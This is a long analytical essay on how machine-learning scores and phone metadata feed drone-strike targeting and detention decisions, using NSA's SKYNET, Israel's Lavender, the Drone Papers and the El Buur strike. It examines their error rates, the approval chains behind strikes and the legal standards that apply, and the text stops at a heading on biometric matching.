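Mistakes about unnamed people rarely come to light. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 413 American drone strikes in Pakistan between June 2004 and February 2015, but could identify fewer than 4% of the dead as named members of al-Qaeda. Many of the others may have belonged to the Taliban or its allies. Just Security cites records in which American officials classed the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims*, a post on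 the blog emptywheel, observes that if nobody names the dead, the NSA never learns that a supposed courier was a journalist.

### Scores learned from known members

Analysts can give a program the records of people they already believe to be members, instead of choosing the signs themselves. The program looks for combinations of features that separate those records from everyone else's, then scores the rest of the population. Somebody sets the score above which a person counts as a suspect. Human Rights Watch describes a version called positive unlabelled learning, in which the program has examples of members but no confirmed examples of non-members, so everyone else is unlabelled.

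The known members are the ones an intelligence service has found. Software trained on them may miss members who are more careful with their phones, and may flag civilians who share the habits of the careless ones. Without confirmed non-members, nobody can count false alarms exactly. Developers can instead treat a random sample of the population as non-members, which is nearly accurate if members are rare.

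The result also depends on who was labelled a member in the training data. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and detained people for belonging to them. Software trained on labels that broad could flag activists as readily as fighters for a strike or an arrest.

### SKYNET

The most detailed public record of such a scoring system is NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), another set of slides about the same program, dated June 2012. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked both sets. The NSA wanted to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It started with a handful of couriers' phones and searched for "different people using phones in similar ways" among about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

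The team computed 80 features for each phone from call records, without using the content of calls. These included the average daily amount of incoming voice calls and the number of different masts the phone had used, since couriers travelled more than most people. This detector did not use data on who contacted whom, so it could in principle find a courier who had never called a known suspect.

The first version averaged the known couriers' features and ranked other phones by how close they were to that average. It performed much worse when the team compared the couriers' phones only with others that had also stayed in the region. The team then used a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of masts. The program learns each tree from a different random part of the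 data. The more trees classify a phone as a courier's, the higher its score.

The NSA had seven known courier phones, each a pairing of a phone number and a SIM card. It left out one phone at a time, trained the program on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked whether the program could find the one left out. It assumed all the random phones belonged to innocent people. The table gives the false alarm rate at the setting where the program missed half the couriers. The last column shows how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones, out of all 55 million, the NSA already had under surveillance.

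| Method | Examples used for training | False alarm rate | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier, all features | Known couriers | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest | Known couriers plus numbers taken from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

The lowest rate depended on extra training examples of doubtful quality. The team found them by searching NSA reports for the word "courier", collecting the mobile numbers in those reports and keeping the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report might not belong to a courier. Selecting examples by their travel also built in some of the behaviour the program was supposed to discover.

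Not every measure improved when the team added the scraped numbers. *Mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by each held-out phone's place in the ranking, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. If the average covers seven phones, a single phone in second place, which scores 1/2, would be enough to bring it to 1/14 even if the other six were far down the list.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said that if the NSA had trained and tested the program on the same records, "their assessment of the fit is completely bullshit" (Nextgov, *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents*, 2016). The slides show that the team held out each courier, which addresses part of this criticism, but it is unclear from them whether the team also held out the random phones. A forest trained on those phones as innocent would rarely flag them, so the measured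 false alarm rate would be too low for phones it had never seen.

In messages to SC Magazine for *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, Ball called random forests a good method but considered the data insufficient and unrepresentative. The numbers were small enough to justify his criticism. A program that finds four couriers out of seven could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The false alarm rate of 0.008% is eight phones in 100,000. If the seven couriers served the same leaders along the same roads, the test showed mainly that the program could find another member of that circle.

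The NSA was encouraged that it was already watching 21 of the top 500 phones, because chance would have produced fewer than one. That is good evidence that the program picked up something of interest to the agency. But the chance figure implies that the NSA was watching roughly 70,000 of the 55 million phones, so the phones under surveillance were a much broader category than couriers' phones. The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency.

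Of the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the NSA thought the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages. The NSA labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, and he "absolutely" denied both. He was already on an American terrorism watch list, so the high score did not independently confirm the label.

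It is only partly fair to use his case, as some have, as proof that the program failed. The program searched for people who moved like al-Qaeda's messengers, and a reporter who met the group's leaders and collected their tapes would move like one. Call records could not show that he was doing this for a television channel.

### A small error rate in a large population

Nextgov multiplied the 0.18% rate by 55 million and got about 99,000 people wrongly flagged. Whether this is a lot depends on how many real couriers the same search would find. The useful measure is precision:

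precision = true flags / (true flags + false flags)

Nobody has published the number of couriers in Pakistan in 2012. Suppose there were 2,000, each with one phone, and the program found half of them, as in the NSA's test, giving 1,000 true flags. A false positive rate of 0.008% across the other phones gives about 4,400 false flags, so the precision is 1,000 / 5,400, or 18.5%. At a rate of 0.18%, there are about 99,000 false flags, and 1% of the flags are correct. The next table varies the assumed number of couriers.

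| Assumed real couriers | Found by the program | Precision at 0.008% | Precision at 0.18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 18.5% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 69% | 9% |

The NSA assumed that all the randomly chosen phones belonged to innocent people, which made the program look slightly worse than it was. If the country had 2,000 couriers, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include about four of theirs, and the program would flag about two of those. If two of the eight false alarms were really couriers, precision would rise from 18.5% to about 23%. Uncertainty about the number of couriers affects the precision estimate much more than this correction does.

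A precision of 18.5% would be remarkable for deciding whom to watch, because almost one in five flagged phones would belong to a courier, compared with one in 27,500 phones overall. But if a list with the same precision were used to decide whom to arrest or kill, more than four in five people on it would be the wrong people.

### What the NSA did with the scores

The slides do not support the implication in some press coverage that SKYNET had sent drones after thousands of innocent Pakistanis. They describe the results as preliminary, and the analytics slides list "courier machine learning models" as one item among many. A person was meant to read the travel reports and "evaluate, add value, prioritize". A courier may also be more useful alive, since following him can lead to the people he serves, as it did when the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one of his couriers.

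According to Just Security, Martin Robbins of the Guardian was among those who questioned how much the scores influenced targeting. Just Security thought it more likely that officials used the scores as one of several sources. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

None of these commentators had inside knowledge of the program, and the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the information. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls rather than their content. His remark confirms that such records contributed to strikes, but he was not talking about SKYNET.

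A score can influence a strike without selecting the target. If the NSA starts watching a phone because the program ranked it highly, an analyst may later treat the surveillance as a second source. The phone would also count as a success if the NSA repeated its top-500 test.

### Two signals from one phone

Analysts rarely rely on a single signal, and it is easiest to calculate how much a second one adds by using odds. Suppose a district has one militant for every 1,000 other men, so the odds that a randomly chosen man is a militant are 1 to 1,000. If he has a travel pattern that is 100 times more common among militants than among other men, the odds rise to 1 to 10. A second, independent signal of equal strength raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

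A second signal adds no evidence if it only repeats what the first showed. For example, one analyst may report that a phone follows a courier-like route, and another that the same phone often connects to masts in towns along that route. The odds then stay at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Multiplying by 100 a second time would wrongly raise them to 10 to 1, or about 91%, for a man who is probably innocent.

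Real signals usually fall between these cases. A record of whom a phone contacts adds some information to a record of where it goes, because a person can make a suspicious journey without calling anyone suspicious. But if the phone belongs to someone other than the suspect, both records implicate the wrong person. A captured document or an informant's first-hand account, obtained without the phone, would protect better against that error.

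Drone video can seem to provide such a check even when it adds little evidence. For example, a crew sends a drone to the house where the phone is and sees a man in the yard. This fits the theory that a militant is at home, but most houses in the district would also have a man in the yard at some time of day. Because the sighting is about as likely at a civilian's house as at a militant's, it barely changes the odds that a militant is there.

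### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Israel's Lavender software scored people in Gaza in this way during the war that began in October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, drew on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software gave most of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

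The features that raise a score are not public. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. According to Human Rights Watch, his examples of suspicious traits included being in a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Such signs lose much of their value in a war. Moving house, for example, stopped being unusual in Gaza after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave the north on 13 October 2023.

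Abraham reports that officers knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. This figure came from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined several hundred randomly chosen people whom Lavender had marked and judged about 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. They spent roughly 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that he was male. This could show them that the software had marked a woman, but not whether it had mistaken a policeman for a fighter.

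The 10% is the share of marks that were wrong, whereas the NSA's 0.008% and 0.18% are shares of innocent phones wrongly flagged. If the 10% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, or about 0.16% of Gaza's non-militant residents. This is close to the NSA's higher rate, which would have made about 99% of the flags in Pakistan wrong, given the assumed 2,000 couriers. A similar rate led to a much smaller share of wrong marks in Gaza because the people the army classed as militants were a much larger share of the population.

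A random sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate the error rate within a few percentage points. The weakness is that the reviewers compared the marks with intelligence files, which may have drawn on the same intercepts as the score. They also checked affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained the software said the training data included civil defence workers.

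The threshold also changed. One officer said the number of marked people kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. An error rate measured at one threshold would normally understate the errors at a looser one.

In April 2024 the Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and it described the tool, Lavender, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". Nover observed in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military had not denied Lavender's existence.

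The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science and AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The presentation is good evidence that the military had scoring software. The public account of how officers used the scores during the war still rests mainly on Abraham's anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or what other intelligence it used with them.

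"Where's Daddy?" tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, a summary of the same reporting. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military had a tool with this function but did not confirm further technical details. The organization considers phone location, whether from masts or GPS, too inaccurate to be the sole basis for a strike on a particular person.

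A strike can still go wrong when the alert is for the right house. Suppose that the mark is right 90% of the time, that the marked man is carrying the phone 90% of the time, and that he is still at home when the bomb lands 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, only 73% of strikes would hit a house with a correctly marked man inside. The second and third 90% figures are invented for illustration, but an officer told Abraham that he had often attacked houses when the target was not there. Such a strike could kill the family and leave the target alive.

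In August 2025 the Guardian and Local Call, a Hebrew-language news site, reported on an Israeli intelligence database that named more than 47,000 people as active members of the two groups' armed wings. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths in all. The military disputed the figures. These numbers do not measure Lavender's precision, because many of the other people killed may have been bystanders whom no software had marked. The 8,900 may also include people who were not fighters, since the database may have listed them on the same evidence that made them targets.

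That month the two outlets also reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, and that officers had used them to prepare airstrikes. A recording can show that the wrong person is holding a phone, which call records alone cannot do, but only if someone who knows the target's voice listens to it before the strike. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its services.

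## How a lethal strike is authorised

A high score or a phone's location may bring a man to officials' attention, but someone still has to approve the attack on him. In a planned strike, several people decide in turn, and each relies on what the previous one passed on. This section describes the American sequence because it has the fullest public record. "Deliberate" strikes go through every step. "Defensive" strikes, which protect American or partner troops in imminent danger, usually need only the regional command's approval, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. There may therefore be far less time for each decision.

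### The decisions in order

| Decision | Who makes it | Machine output they receive | Legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Intelligence or targeting unit | Scores, phone tracks, contact charts | Does he belong to a group the state may fight, and in what role? |
| Legal review | Military or agency lawyers | Usually a summary of that output | May the state use force here, and against him? |
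| Positive identification | Strike commander, advised by analysts | Live video, phone location | Is the person on the screen a lawful target? |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained targeting specialist | Blast model, building map, occupancy tables | How much civilian harm should the attacker expect? |
| Approval | Commander, minister or president | Briefing slides, sometimes live video | Is that harm excessive? Can troops capture him instead? |
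| Last check | Strike commander and aircrew | Live video | Has anything changed since approval? |
| Abort | Strike commander or aircrew | Live video until impact | Must they call off the attack? |

The nomination determines much of what later officials know. For strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, those officials approved a package containing a plan of operation and a "baseball card" with the intelligence on the target, as the reporter Cora Currier explained in Democracy Now!'s *Precisely Wrong* (2015). A short profile can easily leave out where each item came from, and officials would need to know that to judge whether two items are independent.

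Lawyers work from the same file, so if it wrongly describes a taxi driver as a courier, they will review the strike as if the target were a courier. They also check the plan against the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Just Security explains that each regional command derives its rules from the Standing Rules of Engagement, a general document that the American military last updated in 2005.

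Positive identification covers both who a person is and whether he is a lawful target. Analysts may correctly match the man on the screen to a file that wrongly lists him as a fighter. American rules of engagement have commonly required "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful.

To estimate civilian harm, a specialist marks the area that the weapon will affect and looks for homes, schools and other civilian buildings inside it. A smaller warhead, a delayed fuse or a different time of day may reduce the danger. To estimate the remaining danger, the American method uses tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night. The tables give averages, so a house where a family has taken in displaced cousins may contain several times the expected number. The method also leaves out people who are only passing through, so the drone crew has to watch for them.

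Strikes expected to cause more civilian casualties usually need approval from a more senior officer. After approval, the crew keeps watching the target. A Hellfire missile fired from several kilometres away can take 20 or 30 seconds to arrive, and because the crew guides it with a laser, they can often steer it to empty ground if a child appears. To call off an attack that has become unlawful, somebody must notice the change and speak up within those seconds.

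### Questions the data cannot settle

A contact chart can show that a man often calls fighters, but not whether he fights. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a member of an armed group loses civilian protection only if his continuing role is to take part in combat. Anyone else may be attacked only while committing specific acts that directly harm one side in support of the other. The United States takes a broader view of membership, which can cover people who never carry a weapon. On the same evidence, a group's tax collector could therefore be a lawful target under the American reading but not under the ICRC's.

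The first Additional Protocol of 1977 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether the person is one. The United States has not ratified that treaty, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text sets the permissible level of doubt as a percentage. A score could help an officer judge how much doubt remains, but only if he knew its precision for people like the person he is assessing. A list on which most names are wrong, like the SKYNET list under the assumptions used earlier, would leave far too much doubt for an attack.

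Software can estimate that a strike will kill three civilians, but there is no comparable figure for the military advantage of killing a particular commander. Officers have to judge for themselves whether the expected civilian deaths are proportionate to that advantage, and reasonable officers may disagree.

Whether troops can capture a target depends on the risk to the troops, the distance, the host government's consent and how the target's companions would react. Sensors help assess some of these factors, for example by counting guards or finding a landing site. The ordinary law of armed conflict doesn't clearly require an attacker to try capture first, although the ICRC has argued for a limited duty to do so where circumstances allow. The American preference for capture outside war zones comes mostly from policy.

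### The test outside armed conflict

Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The threat must therefore be imminent and arrest must be impossible. Officials also cannot accept expected bystander deaths in return for a military advantage.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a version of this test in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar after their superiors told them that the suspects had a car bomb and could detonate it by remote control. The three were unarmed, and the car contained no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because officials had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead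 of arresting them at the border and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

The judgment is relevant to drone strikes because it examines the whole chain of decisions. A crew that fires in good faith may be acting on an assessment that lost its caveats several steps earlier.

### American rules since 2013

Since 2013 American presidents have set limits on strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* objects that the term has no basis in domestic or international law. A president can loosen the rules for a place by designating it as such an area, as Trump did with parts of Somalia in 2017.

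President Obama's rules are in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). President Trump replaced them with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). President Biden issued his version, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, in 2022. The table covers planned lethal strikes on people who are not American citizens.

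| Rules | Who approves | Certainty about the target | Certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt | Threat and capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Agency head if senior officials all agree and the President has been told; otherwise the President | Near certainty that he is the lawful target and is present | Near certainty | Continuing, imminent threat to Americans; capture not feasible |
| 2017 | Level set in a plan for each campaign; the President for any new group | Reportedly reasonable certainty that he is present | Near certainty | Group fighting or threatening the United States; capture generally preferred |
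| 2022 | The President, for each named person | Near certainty that he belongs to a listed group | Near certainty | Continuing, imminent threat to Americans; capture not feasible |
| 2025 | Senior commanders | Not published | Not published | Target must have a terrorist designation |

The 2013 rules required more scrutiny before approval than the later versions. The agency that proposed a target had to note gaps and contradictory reports in the target's profile, and the National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment. Deputy heads of departments then considered whether they could conclude "with confidence" that the person qualified, and had to take into account credible information that cast doubt on this. Officials reviewed the list of approved people once a year.

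None of the three published texts defines near certainty. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) points out that the 2013 guidance doesn't explain what kind of intelligence is needed. If commanders took near certainty to mean 95% and were right that often, one strike in twenty would still harm a non-combatant. The 2013 text also excludes from its definition of a non-combatant anyone who is "targetable as part of a belligerent party". If analysts wrongly class a passenger as a militant, that mistake makes the strike appear to meet the standard for protecting non-combatants.

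The main change in 2017 was to approve campaigns instead of people. An agency could propose a "persistent campaign" and the rank of the officer who would approve each strike. Its proposal did not have to distinguish named leaders from other targets. Under Biden's memorandum, the President again named the targets. Strikes on unnamed people needed a "variance", which he could grant case by case or in advance for a whole country. All three sets of rules let the President authorise exceptions, and the 2017 and 2022 rules did not apply to troops defending themselves from attack.

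Unnamed officials told CBS News that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive in February 2025 that eased these limits. He confirmed the report with one word, "Correct". According to *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (Ceder, 2025), high-ranking officers can now strike without White House approval if the target already has an official terrorist designation. Hegseth signed the directive at a meeting with Africa Command, and it is unclear whether other commands also received it. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) could not establish when the change took effect.

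A spokesman for the National Security Council defended the new policy in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), saying that "Biden-era bureaucracy" had kept troops from doing their jobs. Commanders had complained that targets got away while officials in Washington deliberated. A senior defence official conceded to CBS News that the faster process raises the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. But more signatures do not necessarily prevent errors if everyone who signs reads the same profile. The 2013 process added a second assessment by another agency and a duty to report contradictory evidence. It isn't publicly known whether either is still required.

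### British and Israeli practice

Britain publishes much less about its approvals. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined the Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. Parliament had not yet approved military action there. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, told MPs that senior ministers had agreed on the need for action, the Attorney General had confirmed a legal basis, and the Defence Secretary had authorised the operation. He justified the strike as self-defence against attacks that Khan was planning in Britain. In 2016 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights disputed part of the government's reasoning. It said that human rights law governs a lethal strike outside an armed conflict, and asked ministers to explain how their policy complied with it.

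In coalition operations, a British officer known as a "red card holder" can stop British forces from taking part in a strike that would break Britain's own rules. The officer is outside the unit that nominated the target, but still depends on the coalition's intelligence. Britain has not published a standard of certainty comparable to the American ones.

Israel's Supreme Court set out conditions for targeted killing in December 2006. The military needs well-founded information about the target's identity and activity, and carries a heavy burden of proof. It may not kill a civilian who takes part in hostilities if it can arrest him without too much risk to soldiers or bystanders. The expected civilian harm must be proportionate, and an independent inquiry must follow each attack. The duty to prefer arrest goes beyond what most governments accept that the law of armed conflict requires. The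 court was partly thinking of territory under Israeli occupation, where arrest is more practical.

Reports from the war in Gaza describe much looser practice. Officers told Abraham that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day but said that the new rules complied with the law. A fixed limit can speed up approval, but twenty deaths might be proportionate for one target and plainly excessive for another. An officer who checks only that the estimate is below the limit has not weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of that strike, as the law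 requires.

### Operation Haymaker

In October 2015 The Intercept published the "Drone Papers", a set of leaked American military slides. They cover the approval of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, and Operation Haymaker, a campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan from January 2012 to February 2013. Press summaries often merge the two.

For targets in Yemen and Somalia, the file went up through the military command to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary, the top national security advisers and their deputies, and then the President. According to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, Obama approved each target but not each strike. The Week's *The 5 biggest takeaways from leaked documents about America's drone war* reports that he took 58 days on average to approve a target, and that the military then had 60 days to attack. Others therefore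 had to judge, up to two months after his approval, whether the man on the screen was the approved target and who was standing beside him.

The rules required two independent forms of intelligence that the target belonged to an approved group, and no contradictory intelligence, according to CBS News. Locating him was harder. A leaked Pentagon study, described in The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, found that the military relied too heavily on signals intelligence from phones and computers because it had few people on the ground and limited surveillance flights. But The Daily Beast's *U.S. Drones Kill on Basis of Little Info* (2015) reports that operators called off many strikes because they could not confirm with near certainty that the person on the video was the target. This is some evidence that the near-certainty standard restrained them.

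Haymaker used phone tracking and had more informants. The slides compare its raids and airstrikes over five months in 2012, and The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* gives these figures. A "jackpot" is a target the mission set out to kill or capture.

| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| People captured | 61 | Not given |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
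| Success rate in the slides | 48% | 70% |

The success rate is the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions, so it leaves out anyone else who died. If the 19 jackpots are among the 155 dead, the other 136 make up 88% of the total. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* explains the widely repeated claim, based on this figure, that almost nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets.

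The nine in ten who were not intended targets probably included fighters travelling with the target, whom American forces could lawfully attack in Afghanistan. The military recorded all 155 as "enemy killed in action", but the source of the leak said that men received this label unless evidence proved otherwise. The slides therefore cannot establish how many civilians died. The five-month figure also comes from one campaign in two mountainous provinces and does not represent American drone strikes as a whole. Over 14 months, Haymaker's airstrikes killed 219 people and produced at least 35 jackpots, so up to 84% of those killed were not the intended targets.

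The raids killed far fewer people and yielded prisoners who could be questioned. But commanders may have sent troops where capture looked easier, so the comparison does not prove that a raid would have worked in place of each airstrike. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely than strikes by crewed aircraft to kill civilians. Much of his work is classified, so outsiders cannot check how similar the missions were.

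One leaked strike request, dated 30 October 2012, shows what an approving officer received. It proposed killing Qari Munib, described as a Taliban subcommander. It required a match between his phone signal and the video, a continuous video lock, visual identification within 24 hours of the strike and a low risk of collateral damage. A coloured bar showed confidence between nine and ten out of ten.

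Less than a week later, intelligence staff picked up the signal at a compound where Munib was known to sleep. The drone showed five men of fighting age in the area. Analysts linked the signal to one man in a robe and white cap. They watched him walk up a ridge with two others and return, and declared a positive identification when he came out again. The missile killed one person, whose identity the slide recorded as "pending". NATO later announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib, but it gave a date several days after the drone strike. Either NATO described the operation inaccurately, or the drone killed someone else.

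The signal alone did not show which of the five men was carrying Munib's phone. If the phone's position had followed the man up the ridge and back, that would have narrowed the choice to him and his two companions. It is unclear from the published slides how the analysts chose among the three.

### The strike near El Buur

The fullest public record of one American drone strike in Africa comes from a military inquiry that The Intercept obtained under freedom of information law. The Pulitzer Center (2023) republished The Intercept's investigation, which adds interviews with the victims' family and Somali officials.

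On 1 April 2018 Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam were travelling to see relatives near El Buur, in central Somalia. They accepted a lift from men in a maroon pickup. An American special operations task force, which had been preparing for months, was watching the pickup on live drone video. Task force staff logged each adult male, or "ADM", who got in or out.

Analysts disagreed about how many people were on board, though none thought any was a woman or a child. They agreed on a number and reported it without mentioning the disagreement. The task force fired, believing it was attacking four men from al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the area. Staff then saw what they took to be a single survivor running from the vehicle and fired again seconds later. The runner was Luul, carrying Mariam. Her brother found both bodies about 60 metres from the truck.

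| Who counted | People in the pickup |
|---|---|
| Task force, before the strike | Four men, after a disagreement |
| Task force, soon after the strike | Five men |
| Its most experienced analysts, on later review | Five adults, one of them a woman, and a child |
| Somali government sources | Seven people |

The day after the strike, Africa Command announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. It admitted the two civilian deaths a year later, according to PBS's *U.S. military admits civilian deaths in Somalia airstrike* (2019). Airwars puts the toll at up to four civilians and up to five fighters. The Somali sources said that one of the dead men, Yusuf Dahir Ali, was a student travelling home.

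The investigating officer ruled out poor video quality as a cause. He wrote that time was "the biggest factor", because the later reviewers could replay the footage methodically while the team on duty felt pressure to report quickly. The team's four members had between six months and eight years of experience in video analysis. The officer recommended that senior analysts remind their teams before each shift that accuracy matters more than speed. The task force's slides also include a requirement to report any discrepancy to its command at any stage of a strike.

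He nevertheless found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement and that nothing in the procedures had caused the mistake. The first finding is possible even though civilians died, because compliance depends on whether officers reached the required certainty on the information they had. The second is hard to accept, because the woman was visible in the recording and the procedures allowed a strike while the people reading the video disagreed about something as basic as the number of passengers. Whether the attack met the legal duty to take all feasible precautions depends largely on whether the task force could have waited, and the released pages do not explain why it hurried.

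Sarah Harrison, a Pentagon lawyer at the time, asked why the task force had not made another assessment of near certainty before firing the second missile. Luul was in the open, wearing a garment that covered her whole body, and a former analyst of such strikes told The Intercept that women in Somalia are easy to distinguish from men by day. The task force seems to have applied its first assessment to her because she had come out of the truck.

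The standard in force may have been weaker than the published rules suggest. A later Biden administration review found that forces in some countries reportedly required near certainty only for women and children, and applied a lower standard to men. Donald Bolduc, who had commanded American special operations in Africa, said men of fighting age counted as legitimate targets if they were with suspected members in the group's territory. By that standard, the student's presence in the truck could have been enough to make him a target. The other men included the local head of al-Shabaab's police, a tax collector and a poet. Under the ICRC's test, the tax collector and the poet were probably also civilians, unless they had a combat role.

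### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. The Trump administration said they were smuggling drugs for the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. By the end of the year such strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific had killed more than 100 people. Months earlier, Ceder had reported that a cartel's terrorist designation, together with the new approval rules, would let military leaders fire on its members under a shorter chain of command. But under American law a designation mainly blocks money and criminalises support, and does not create an armed conflict.

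The administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. It argued that the cartels are armed and organised, that their drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and that this amounts to an attack on the country. Supporters add that some cartels fight the Mexican army with heavy weapons, and that the United States has long treated goods that finance an enemy's war effort as lawful targets. On this view, the boat crews are combatants or are helping move military cargo, and the President may use the same powers against them as against al-Qaeda.

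Most specialists in the law of armed conflict who have commented publicly reject this. They say the situation fails the usual test for an armed conflict because the crews had not been fighting American forces. Deaths from drugs that people buy and take are a grave harm, but they are not hostilities. Fighting between a cartel and Mexico would not by itself put the United States at war with another gang off Venezuela. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said in October 2025 that the strikes violated human rights law. The critics have the stronger case, because under the administration's argument almost any deadly trade would count as a war.

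If the critics are right, better surveillance could not have made these strikes lawful. Even near certainty that everyone on a boat was a smuggler would justify only interception and arrest, which the U.S. Coast Guard carries out routinely. If the administration is right, it must still show that the people or the cargo were lawful targets. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing that officials thought they had to show only a connection to a designated group, not identify the people on board. That resembles a signature strike, with the boat and its route used to identify the target.

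Armed conflict would not make every attack lawful either. The first strike on 2 September left two men clinging to the wreckage, and a later strike killed them. Officials said the commander had acted lawfully to destroy the boat. But the law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, and the Pentagon's own manual gives an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order.

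Two men survived another strike in October 2025, and the navy picked them up. The administration sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador, although under its theory of an armed conflict it could have held them as enemy fighters. Detention would have let them challenge that theory in an American court. Ecuador released its citizen after prosecutors found no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

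## How automated data leads to arrest and detention

Several officials have to approve a planned American strike, but an arrest that starts with an automated flag may depend on one soldier or policeman, partly because he can release the person if the flag is wrong. The possibility of release is a fair reason to accept weaker evidence for a ten-minute stop, but not to hold someone for months on that evidence.

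Suppose a drone's camera shows two men digging beside a road at night. An analyst sends the location to a patrol, which questions the men and scans their fingerprints. One man's prints match an entry on a watchlist. The patrol now has a reason to hold him that is unrelated to the digging. Its report of the match goes into the file that an officer or judge will read when deciding whether to keep him in detention. A camera at a gate or an intercepted message can start the same sequence without an analyst if software sends the alert straight to an officer's phone.

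The officer usually sees a name and an instruction, but not the data behind them. He can check whether he has stopped the right person, but rarely whether that person belongs on the list. A mistake about either can lead to a wrongful detention.

### Biometric matching

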